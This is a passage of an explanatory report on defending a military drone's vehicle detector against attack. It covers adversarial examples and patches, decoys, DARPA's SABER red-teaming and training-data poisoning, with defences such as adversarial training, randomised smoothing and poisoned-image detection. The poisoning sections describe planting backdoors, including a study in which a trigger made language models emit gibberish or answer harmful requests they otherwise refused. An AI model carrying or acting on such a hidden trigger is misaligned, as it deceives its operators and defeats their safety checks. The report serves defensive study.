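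The evidence that patching and proper configuration still work against AI attackers is encouraging but thin. Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026), an opinion piece, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, yet failed to find new ways into fully patched, properly configured systems. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a fully patched computer may still contain zero-days, which by definition have no patch. Perhaps good configuration prevented the model from exploiting the flaws it found. Both results come from Anthropic's own tests.

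Alex Hornberger, a technical director at DISA, said in December 2026 that he can't protect everything, and he recommended limiting what attackers can do once they get in (MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*). Two ways to do this are to restrict administrators' accounts and to divide a network into small zones with checks between them, which is called microsegmentation. For the detector, the account that trains a model shouldn't be able to send it to the drones, and the contractor from the fake login page shouldn't be able to reach the weights. Hornberger also wants programme offices to concentrate on eight to ten activities instead of 10,000 controls. That focus might have helped the people in the 2020 audit who never checked whether their settings worked.

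Such measures need people who understand them. Stanton wants network staff to requalify regularly, as soldiers do at the firing range (MeriTalk's *Stanton Calls for Weapon-System Mindset to Improve Cyber Readiness*). He is also wary of giving this work to AI agents. If an agent changes a network setting that nobody understands, the defenders could themselves cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire.

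### Basic security and the camera

Many security specialists would fund basic security first. In *Advances in artificial intelligence require new level of cyber security*, Barlet argues that even the most advanced AI may collapse under attack without a sound foundation. He works for Illumio, a cybersecurity company, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the audits support it. An enemy who can guess a password in seconds has no reason to spend 12 hours reconstructing training images. If an intruder replaces the model's weights, any earlier test for adversarial inputs becomes useless, because the developers tested a different model.

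Even a perfectly secure network doesn't stop an adversary from changing what the camera sees. A detector with untampered weights, encrypted links and locked-down accounts can still mistake a launcher under a patterned sheet for a lorry. Network security also doesn't protect the weights on a captured drone.

Both arguments hold, and which problem comes first depends on how weak basic security is. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers. A hostile weights file would hide all of them, and the developers put the chance of one getting through at 10%. Patterned sheets hide 5 launchers either way. On average, intrusion hides 10 launchers and the sheets hide 5, so the platform should be funded first. If signing, monitoring and better passwords cut the chance of intrusion to 1%, intrusion hides 1 launcher on average, while the sheets still hide 5. More spending on the network would then make very little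 difference.

The figures are invented, and a real team would have trouble estimating either one. They also leave out the link between the two attacks. An enemy who has stolen the weights can test thousands of patterns on the copy before cutting any cloth, and may then hide many more than 5.

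## Testing a model against inputs made to mislead it

The number of launchers an enemy can hide under patterned sheets depends on how the example detector turns pixels into an answer. An image classifier may change its answer after alterations too small for a person to notice, if someone calculates them from the model's weights. Developers can run this calculation on their own model before an enemy does. Testing whether the alterations still work as paint or cloth on a vehicle filmed from a moving drone is harder.

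### Why small changes add up

A linear model is much simpler than the detector. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average absolute size of its weights is 0.1. A positive score means "launcher". An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score, which falls by

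1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the score was 0.5 before the attack, it is now −0.5. Under the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−score), the probability of a launcher falls from 62% to 38%, so the label flips even though no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if every weight is 0.1 in size.

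Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation and extended it to networks with many layers. Their formula, the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and L is the loss. The term ∇ₓL lists how quickly the loss rises as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each of these rates, and ε is the size of the change the attacker makes to each value. The attacker raises the loss by changing the picture and leaves the model's weights as they are.

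With ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, set at 0.25, a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An operator therefore can't rely on low confidence to flag a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed a well-known classifier's label for a photograph with ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

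The linear explanation is probably incomplete. Many networks behave like a patchwork of linear models, each valid for a limited range of inputs. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version would fall in the same patch. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they fall in different patches, and that the attack crosses more patch boundaries than a random change. The formula works anyway, so developers shouldn't count on a less linear design to solve the problem.

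The slope of the loss changes as the picture changes, so one large step can miss the picture that misleads the model most. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a stronger attack, called projected gradient descent, that takes many small steps and recalculates the slope after each. If a step takes a pixel further than ε from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.03, a pixel pushed the same way five times ends up 0.03 from where it started. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), runs from different random starting points tend to reach similar losses, which suggests that few attacks based on slopes alone would do much better. A team that tests its model only with the one-step formula may overestimate the model's resistance to such attacks.

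### Attacking a model through a substitute

An attacker without the weights can prepare the changes on a substitute model, as Microsoft's red team did. If the changes also mislead the real model, researchers say the attack transfers. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method.

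| What the attacker had | Accuracy left after the attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training data | 8% |
| Design and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

When the attacker also trained the substitute on blurred photographs, which stood in for a different camera, the network kept 20%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping weights and training data secret, but in their own results complete secrecy lowered the error rate by only 10 percentage points, and the network was still wrong more than four times in five. They warn that results will vary with the model, and the one they tested was weak to begin with. The example detector is already only partly secret, because its developers started from an open-weight model.

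Two other defences aim to make the model harder for an attacker to predict. In the first, the owner splits the training data, trains several models and keeps the others as replacements in case someone steals the one in use. In a test with three models, each trained on a third of the data, each model's accuracy was only 10–12% under an attack by someone with no inside knowledge, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence scrambled the pixels before the model processed them. This made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

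### From the image file to the field

To change every pixel slightly, an attacker needs access to the image file, which requires a conventional cyberattack on the drone or its network. An attacker outside the network has to change the scene instead, usually with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that covers a limited area in strong colours. The patch has to work at sizes and angles the attacker doesn't choose, in changing light, and through dust or branches.

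Patches and stickers have worked at close range. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, republished a 2022 account of two tests on cars. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put small stickers on a road and made a Tesla's autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. A team at McAfee, a security company, altered a speed-limit sign so that a car accelerated to 85 miles an hour in a 35-mile zone. Misleading a drone may be harder because it may circle a launcher at any height, while a car passes a road sign at a short and predictable distance. Printed patterns can also fail on the ground. The Dakota Digital Academy describes a sweater whose pattern hides its wearer from recognition software in controlled settings but generally fails outside them.

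In a RAND test, Zhang and colleagues attached patterned patches to a Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and had a professional drone photographer film it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three models that would search the video. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. With printed patches, the models marked the Jeep as two separate objects at about 100 feet. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

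The three models were poorly suited to the job, which makes the result harder to interpret. None had a class for Jeeps, two weren't meant for use in the desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. But all three detected the Jeep as an object in most of the unpatched frames.

Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft would take patches the size of football fields, which are too large to use on moving vehicles. The size needed depends on the camera as well as the height, because a patch fails when it covers too few pixels, and a longer lens makes it cover more. The example detector's developers should therefore record how many pixels the vehicle fills in each test, because a result given only as a height in feet won't hold for another camera.

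They also argue that, in video, even a patch that works in 99% of frames will let the model identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they say is enough to track it. That figure is correct for 30 frames a second. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so the patch's failures tend to come in runs, and it could work throughout one pass of the drone and fail throughout the next. Software that starts a track from a single detection will also start one from a single false alarm.

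The researchers then tested the attack on synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. They simulated a foot-wide metal reflector on each vehicle, which appears as a bright spot in the image. The model's mean average precision, which measures how accurately it locates and labels objects, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. An enemy using this trick would gain little once the other side noticed it, and the bright spots might attract closer inspection.

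In a test on voice recordings, cruder methods misled a speaker-recognition program more often than adversarial noise did. The program named the right speaker 82% of the time. Adversarial noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%.

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a review for the US Air Force, similarly found that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a system with ordinary protections. It also warned that an attack prepared on a more accessible model may also work against a protected one.

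The evidence supports RAND's conclusion for small patches seen from far away, but doesn't show whether it holds for a low-flying drone. The Jeep test covered one vehicle and a few patterns. It also dealt only with hiding, since Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work. A decoy is easier for an enemy to use because it only has to resemble something worth attacking, which takes no fine detail or knowledge of the model.

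### Decoys and coverings in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have set out wooden and inflatable copies of launchers, radars and vehicles. Photographs and manufacturers' accounts document the decoys, but claims about how many missiles they have drawn come mostly from the side that built them. A decoy that draws a missile may have fooled a person watching a video feed, so the hit is evidence about image recognition only if a model chose the target.

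The best-known covering is the layer of car tyres seen on the wings of Russian bombers in satellite pictures from 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane. It is an inference that Russian crews intended this, since early commentators also suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones.

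Showing that the tyres protected a bomber from a particular weapon would require that weapon's output for the same aircraft with and without them, which neither side has a reason to publish. But the detector's developers can test the idea on their own model by photographing a truck bare, then under tyres, nets and cut branches, and comparing how often the detector finds it. The test should include ordinary clutter because soldiers will use it whether or not they are thinking about AI.

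### Testing under battlefield conditions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has set up a programme to attack military AI systems in realistic exercises. In a presentation to possible contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) said that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. RAND's researchers took the practical difficulties as a sign of lower risk. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, instead calls the risks "largely unknown".

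DARPA's view is the safer one for someone who has to approve a system. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. An enemy usually has less access, so laboratory results tend to overstate the threat, but they may understate it if the enemy combines methods that researchers have tested separately.

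SABER's red team will combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, intrusion and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radios and sensors). The team could, for instance, jam a drone's radio link so that no human can correct the model, then manipulate what the drone's sensors pick up. Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

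The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain, and the attackers try to reduce its average speed. The second uses a drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the attackers to consider several sensors: cameras and laser ranging on the vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drone.

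Bastian's presentation scores the red team with the formula

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 8, so that P is 0.4, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.6. With equal weights, R is 2. SABER requires a 20% improvement over the first experiment by the third, which here means an R of 2.4. The team could reach that figure by cutting T to 0.3 and C to 0.55, without slowing the vehicle further. A commander who wants to know what the vehicle can withstand therefore needs to see P separately.

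The drone exercise needs extra care because the slides list its measure under attack as the mission failure rate. If that rate were used as P in the formula, a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the red team's score.

In February 2026, DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SIGNAL Media describes four months of planning before the first exercise. If planning started when the contract was awarded, the drone exercise would end around December 2027.

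The example detector's developers can't wait that long, but they can run a smaller version of the exercise. They would begin with projected gradient descent on stored pictures, using public tools from DARPA's earlier GARD programme, and then print the patterns that work best. A drone would film the same truck with and without them, at several heights and angles, in morning and midday light. The developers should also test a plain sheet of the same size. If it hides the truck just as well, the pattern isn't causing the detector to miss the truck, and the detector is vulnerable to ordinary camouflage.

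### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, the training program creates altered versions of the images, keeps the correct labels and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. It makes new versions as the weights change. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit reader this way, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates between 86% and 91%. The adversarially trained model was still overconfident when wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

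The model's error rate on unaltered digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But recognizing digits is an easy task, and the National Academies found that performance often falls as resistance to attack rises. They added that researchers don't understand this trade-off well, even on standard test sets.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose the ordinary detector finds 95% of bare vehicles and 10% of disguised ones, while an adversarially trained version finds 88% and 50%. If s is the share of vehicles in disguise, the two versions do equally well when

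0.95(1 − s) + 0.10s = 0.88(1 − s) + 0.50s

which gives s ≈ 0.15. These figures are invented, but with them the trained version finds more vehicles overall only if the enemy disguises more than about 15% of them. An army that cares mostly about launchers, which an enemy would disguise first, should do the calculation for launchers alone.

The method also takes more computing. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that a model trained on one-step attacks remains vulnerable to multi-step ones, and that training on attacks with k steps takes about k times as long. With a ten-step attack, eight hours of training would become about 80. Projected gradient descent is still the most widely used way of making the altered pictures, according to *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024). *Finite Gaussian Neurons* reports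 that the model may also need to be larger, and that the researchers who introduced this training method made their networks ten times bigger. Ten times as many weights would increase the detector's size from 25 megabytes to 250, which may not fit on the drone.

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks its developers thought of. A detector trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a bold patch, and the National Academies warn that such defences don't work against novel attacks. RAND's radar test shows how quickly retraining can help once somebody has identified the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a countermeasure takes days or weeks to develop and a software update takes hours to install. The time needed to notice an attack is much less certain, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms.

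### Comparing sensors

A printed pattern that misleads a camera does nothing to radar, so an army can compare several sensors. Suppose three sensors each miss a launcher 10% of the time, independently, and the system reports a launcher when at least two detect it. The system then misses 2.8% of launchers. If a printed pattern makes the camera miss every launcher, both remaining sensors have to detect it, and the system misses 19%.

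If the developers let any single sensor raise the alarm, only 1% of launchers would escape detection with the camera blinded. But if each sensor also raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, this rule produces false alarms in 14% of them, compared with 0.7% under the two-of-three rule. It would also help an enemy with many decoys, since each decoy would need to fool only one sensor.

Sensors also don't always fail independently. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in which an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and laser ranging, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

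RAND's researchers recommend keeping a continuous track of each object even when its label changes. If the system labels a vehicle a truck in one frame and a building in the next, the vehicle is still in the same place. Disagreement between sensors, or a label that keeps changing, can also be the first visible sign of an attack, so the system should send such cases to a person.

If the drone can carry only a camera, its developers can still compare results across image sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each picture and running models made for different scales, because a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. This takes more computing power and doesn't help against a good decoy, which looks right at every size. Heat, radio emissions or movement might reveal a decoy, but a camera alone records only movement.

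### Guarantees from random noise

Testing a model after adversarial training can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for a limited set of changes to the input. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect on that answer because the added noise is much larger.

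Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

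To compare an alteration with R, the developers square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. An alteration of size 0.64 could change 1,000 values by about 5 brightness levels each, or a single value by 163 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

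| Noise (σ) | Right answer on unaltered pictures | Radius guaranteed | Right answer, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Their program estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also takes time. If the detector needed 1,000 noisy copies of every frame at 30 frames a second, the drone's small computer would have to run the model 30,000 times a second. The developers could instead smooth only a few frames or do the work on the ground.

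A greater difficulty for a vehicle detector is that the guarantee covers only small changes to the image, up to the radius of 0.64. Suppose a patch fills 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.3. The total change is 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26, which is about 40 times that radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers are working on guarantees for other kinds of change, and that others have proved limits to what smoothing can do. In its standard form, smoothing suits a threat such as an intruder who makes faint changes to the video on its way to the model, but it offers no guarantee against a patterned sheet over a launcher.

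## Keeping false data out of training and live feeds

An enemy who can alter a model's training data can choose a pattern for hiding a launcher and let the developers train the model to respond to it. Once the model is finished, the enemy has to search for a pattern that it already handles badly. In the largest experiment of its kind, 250 false documents planted a backdoor in language models whether they had 600 million weights or 13 billion. There is less evidence on image recognition, and a Dutch study of military vehicles found the attack much harder to carry out.

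### Wrong labels, altered pictures and backdoors

The simplest kind of data poisoning changes the labels, as when someone at a brigade relabels launchers as lorries. With enough wrong labels, the example detector misses launchers everywhere. Developers can catch this fairly easily, because the detector will do badly on any correctly labelled test that includes launchers.

An attacker can also alter the pictures and leave the labels alone, which researchers call a clean-label attack. Suppose the attacker adds a faint texture to 300 pictures of lorries. Anyone who checks them sees a lorry labelled "lorry". But the texture helps to predict the label, so the model learns to associate the two. If a launcher is later hidden under a sheet with the same texture, the model may classify it as a lorry. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation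 TNO, considers this a more realistic attack for someone who can reach only the raw pictures. It is also harder, since the change must escape human notice and still affect the model.

Either method can plant a backdoor. For example, the attacker could take 100 pictures of launchers, add a white triangle to each roof and change the labels to "lorry". Training then adjusts the weights to link the triangle to "lorry", because this lowers the loss on those pictures. Thousands of other launchers have no triangle and keep their correct labels, so the detector still recognises them. After training, it mislabels launchers only when they have the triangle, which the enemy can paint on real ones.

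An ordinary accuracy test misses this backdoor. If the developers test the detector on 10,000 held-back photographs and none shows a triangle, nothing sets off the backdoor and the score stays the same. If they draw the test photographs at random from the poisoned collection, about ten will show the triangle, but those ten will also have the false label. The detector's output, "lorry", will match the label and be counted as correct. Even with the labels corrected, the errors would lower the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

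In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, described in Agenda Digitale's *"Avvelenare" un LLM è più facile del previsto*, researchers replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to repeat clinical errors but still passed the standard tests.

### From web pages to 250 documents

Developers of large models collect much of their data from the public web and have very little control over it. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) summarises their findings in joint guidance on AI data security, which it issued that May with agencies from the US, Britain and New Zealand.

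Some large image collections are only lists of links and captions. If a linked website's address expires, an attacker can buy it and put up different pictures, which anyone who downloads the collection afterwards will receive. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection of 700 million images. Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself twice a month at known times, so an attacker could make false edits just before the copy is made, leaving editors no time to remove them. Researchers estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this.

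At that time, researchers usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer. If an attacker has to poison 0.1% of the data, attacking a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share of poisoned training data matters. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set of training text at random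 places. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, the trigger was "sudo", a command that lets a user run programs with higher privileges. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without training the model further for a particular task.

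They measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as one picked from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

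Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model still learned the backdoor, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This is likely because larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different behaviour. They resumed training a half-trained public model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

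The last set of experiments by Souly and colleagues may matter most to an army that adapts a finished model to its own work. They further trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Outside contractors often write such examples, and an enemy might infiltrate a contractor more easily than a classified network, though the researchers note that few studies have examined how practical this is.

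These experiments differ from an attack on a military system in several ways. Commercial developers train their models further to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive that. In the German experiment, extra training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Making a model produce gibberish is also a simple goal, and teaching it to leave one enemy brigade out of its summaries might take many more documents.

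The study also doesn't support ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents posted online can plant a backdoor in "an LLM of any size". The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to post more than 250, because developers filter what they collect. All the models processed text, so 250 isn't a threshold for the example detector.

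### Backdoors in detectors of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in a model much closer to the detector. They found no large public collection of military pictures, so they built their own, MilCivVeh, from public sources. It has 1,456 images showing 2,438 vehicles in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Most of the images were taken from the ground, so they are a weak stand-in for drone footage.

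The researchers added a small colourful square to the corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then trained two widely used detection models, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on the altered data. In the table, attack success is the share of test images with the square that the model wrongly labelled as trucks. The F1 score, measured on images without the square, combines the share of vehicles the model identified with the share of its labels that were right. The ranges cover nine sizes of square.

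| Model | Poisoned training images | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | Not applicable | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | Not applicable | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

This was a poor backdoor. When it succeeded in about half of attempts, the model had become so bad at ordinary pictures that any accuracy test would have exposed the problem. The models also called clean pictures trucks about as often as they did pictures with the square, and sometimes more often. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and the square contributed little.

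The contrast with the language models may be smaller than the percentages suggest, because 20% of 1,456 images is about 290, close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The Dutch team tested only one size of data set, so their results don't show whether an attacker would need 20,000 poisoned images in a set of 100,000 or only a few hundred. Developers should assume a few hundred could be enough until someone tests larger sets.

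The team then built a program, AutoDetect, to find the poisoned images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds roads and trees well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect averages the rebuilding error over windows of 25 by 25 pixels and finds the window with the highest average in each picture. It treats the picture as suspicious if that error is unusually large compared with errors from pictures known to be clean.

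On the military pictures, AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.941, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. An older patch finder scored 0.902 on the same pictures, and a method from factory inspection scored 0.538. The share of poisoned pictures that AutoDetect catches depends on the error threshold the user sets, and the team didn't publish that share for the military set. AutoDetect correctly sorted 95% of a collection of everyday photographs, half of which were poisoned.

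AutoDetect works best when the patch is at least as large as its window. On everyday photographs, its score fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can do much harm. But in their own tests with 30% of images poisoned, the attack's highest success rate against YOLOv10, 39%, came from the 10-pixel patch. The results were erratic, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat small patches as safe.

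### Looking for bad pictures among 100,000

The detector's developers can't study all 100,000 photographs closely, so they might start with a random 500. If s is the poisoned share, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned picture is about

1 − (1 − s)^500

| Poisoned share | Poisoned pictures in 100,000 | Average number in a sample of 500 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
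| 0.1% | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the dataset doesn't contain 1,000 poisoned pictures, but poor evidence that it doesn't contain 100. The developers would need to inspect about 3,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 100.

The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned picture. If the inspector recognises only one in five of those checked, the chance of finding at least one drops to 63% for 1,000 poisoned pictures and 10% for 100. The chance may be close to zero for a clean-label attack, because both the picture and the label look right.

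Developers can improve their checks by considering what an enemy would want to mislabel. If an enemy relabels launchers as lorries, the false labels will be among the pictures labelled "lorry". If there are 20,000 of those pictures and 100 actually show launchers, a random sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one launcher. That is more than twice the chance with a random 500 from the whole dataset, for the same amount of work.

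An automatic filter can narrow the search further. If a set of 100,000 pictures contains 100 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 90 poisoned pictures and 4,995 clean ones. A person would need about 14 hours to check those 5,085 pictures at ten seconds each, compared with about 278 hours for the whole set. The ten poisoned pictures that the filter missed would stay in the training data, and nobody knows whether ten are enough for a backdoor in this detector.

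### Defences and their failures

The May 2025 guidance recommends that developers keep a provenance record of where each item came from and who has changed it. The record should be a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not remove them. A cropped or resized picture gets its own entry. For the detector, such a ledger might show that one account at a brigade changed 500 labels in a single night. The developers could then remove those pictures, retrain, and warn other teams that used them. But they couldn't tell from the ledger alone whether the changes were correct, or whether any errors were honest mistakes or sabotage.

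Signing data protects the pictures from alteration after someone has vouched for them. The agencies recommend signing the original data set and having each person sign their revisions. Developers check the database's certificate before every training run, and if the check fails, they stop and audit the data. If the collection is a list of web links, the person who compiles it can attach a hash to each picture so that later users can discard any that have changed.

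Signatures don't protect against data that was poisoned before it was signed. An enemy could paint white triangles on ordinary lorries and park them where the brigades' drones fly. The photographs would be genuine, the labels correct and every signature valid, yet the detector might learn that a triangle means "lorry". Liezenga and colleagues also raise the possibility of physical patches on vehicles or buildings that an enemy expects the other side to photograph. They tested only patches added by computer, so their work doesn't show how well physical patches would succeed.

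Material gathered freely from the web has no trusted original to sign digitally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites, since an attacker would have to alter most of those sites. They also say an organisation that can't check such material properly shouldn't use it.

Outlier checks, such as AutoDetect, search for items that differ from the rest. They can miss small patches, and a program that examines only pixels won't detect a false label on an untouched photograph. The agencies admit that subtle edits that look valid to a human reviewer are difficult to defend against. Outlier checks can also flag genuine data, such as the first photograph of a new enemy launcher, half covered in snow. A person should review flagged pictures, because a program that deletes them automatically could remove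 a picture the army needs.

The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. Five months later, Souly and colleagues published strong evidence against this advice for language models, finding that a hundred times more clean examples barely weakened the backdoor. More clean data may still help against scattered wrong labels.

The guidance briefly covers held-back test sets, calling for training, development and evaluation data that don't overlap. Otherwise, a model could score well on pictures it has already learned. A test set can reveal broad damage, such as the fall in F1 score in the Dutch experiment, but only if its labels are right. The developers should therefore photograph some vehicles themselves instead of taking every test picture from the brigades.

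A clean test set doesn't reveal a backdoor, because it doesn't contain the trigger. Developers can add triangles, stripes and coloured squares to the test pictures and see whether the labels change, but they will find only the triggers they think to try.

Developers can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger by comparing several models. The agencies recommend combining models so that the others can outvote one that has been poisoned. The detector's developers could train a separate model on each of the three brigades' photographs. If one brigade's pictures contain the triangle backdoor, the model trained on them would label a marked launcher as a lorry while the other two would still label it correctly, and the disagreement would alert an operator. But each model would have only a third of the data and would probably be less accurate. All three would also start from the same downloaded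 weights, so a backdoor in those weights could affect every vote.

### False reports in a working system

Poisoned training data change a model's weights, and fixing this usually means retraining the model. False data in a live feed don't change the weights, but they can lead a system that works as designed to a wrong conclusion. Once staff find a forged report, they can delete it and run the analysis again, but they may have only minutes to catch it before somebody acts on it.

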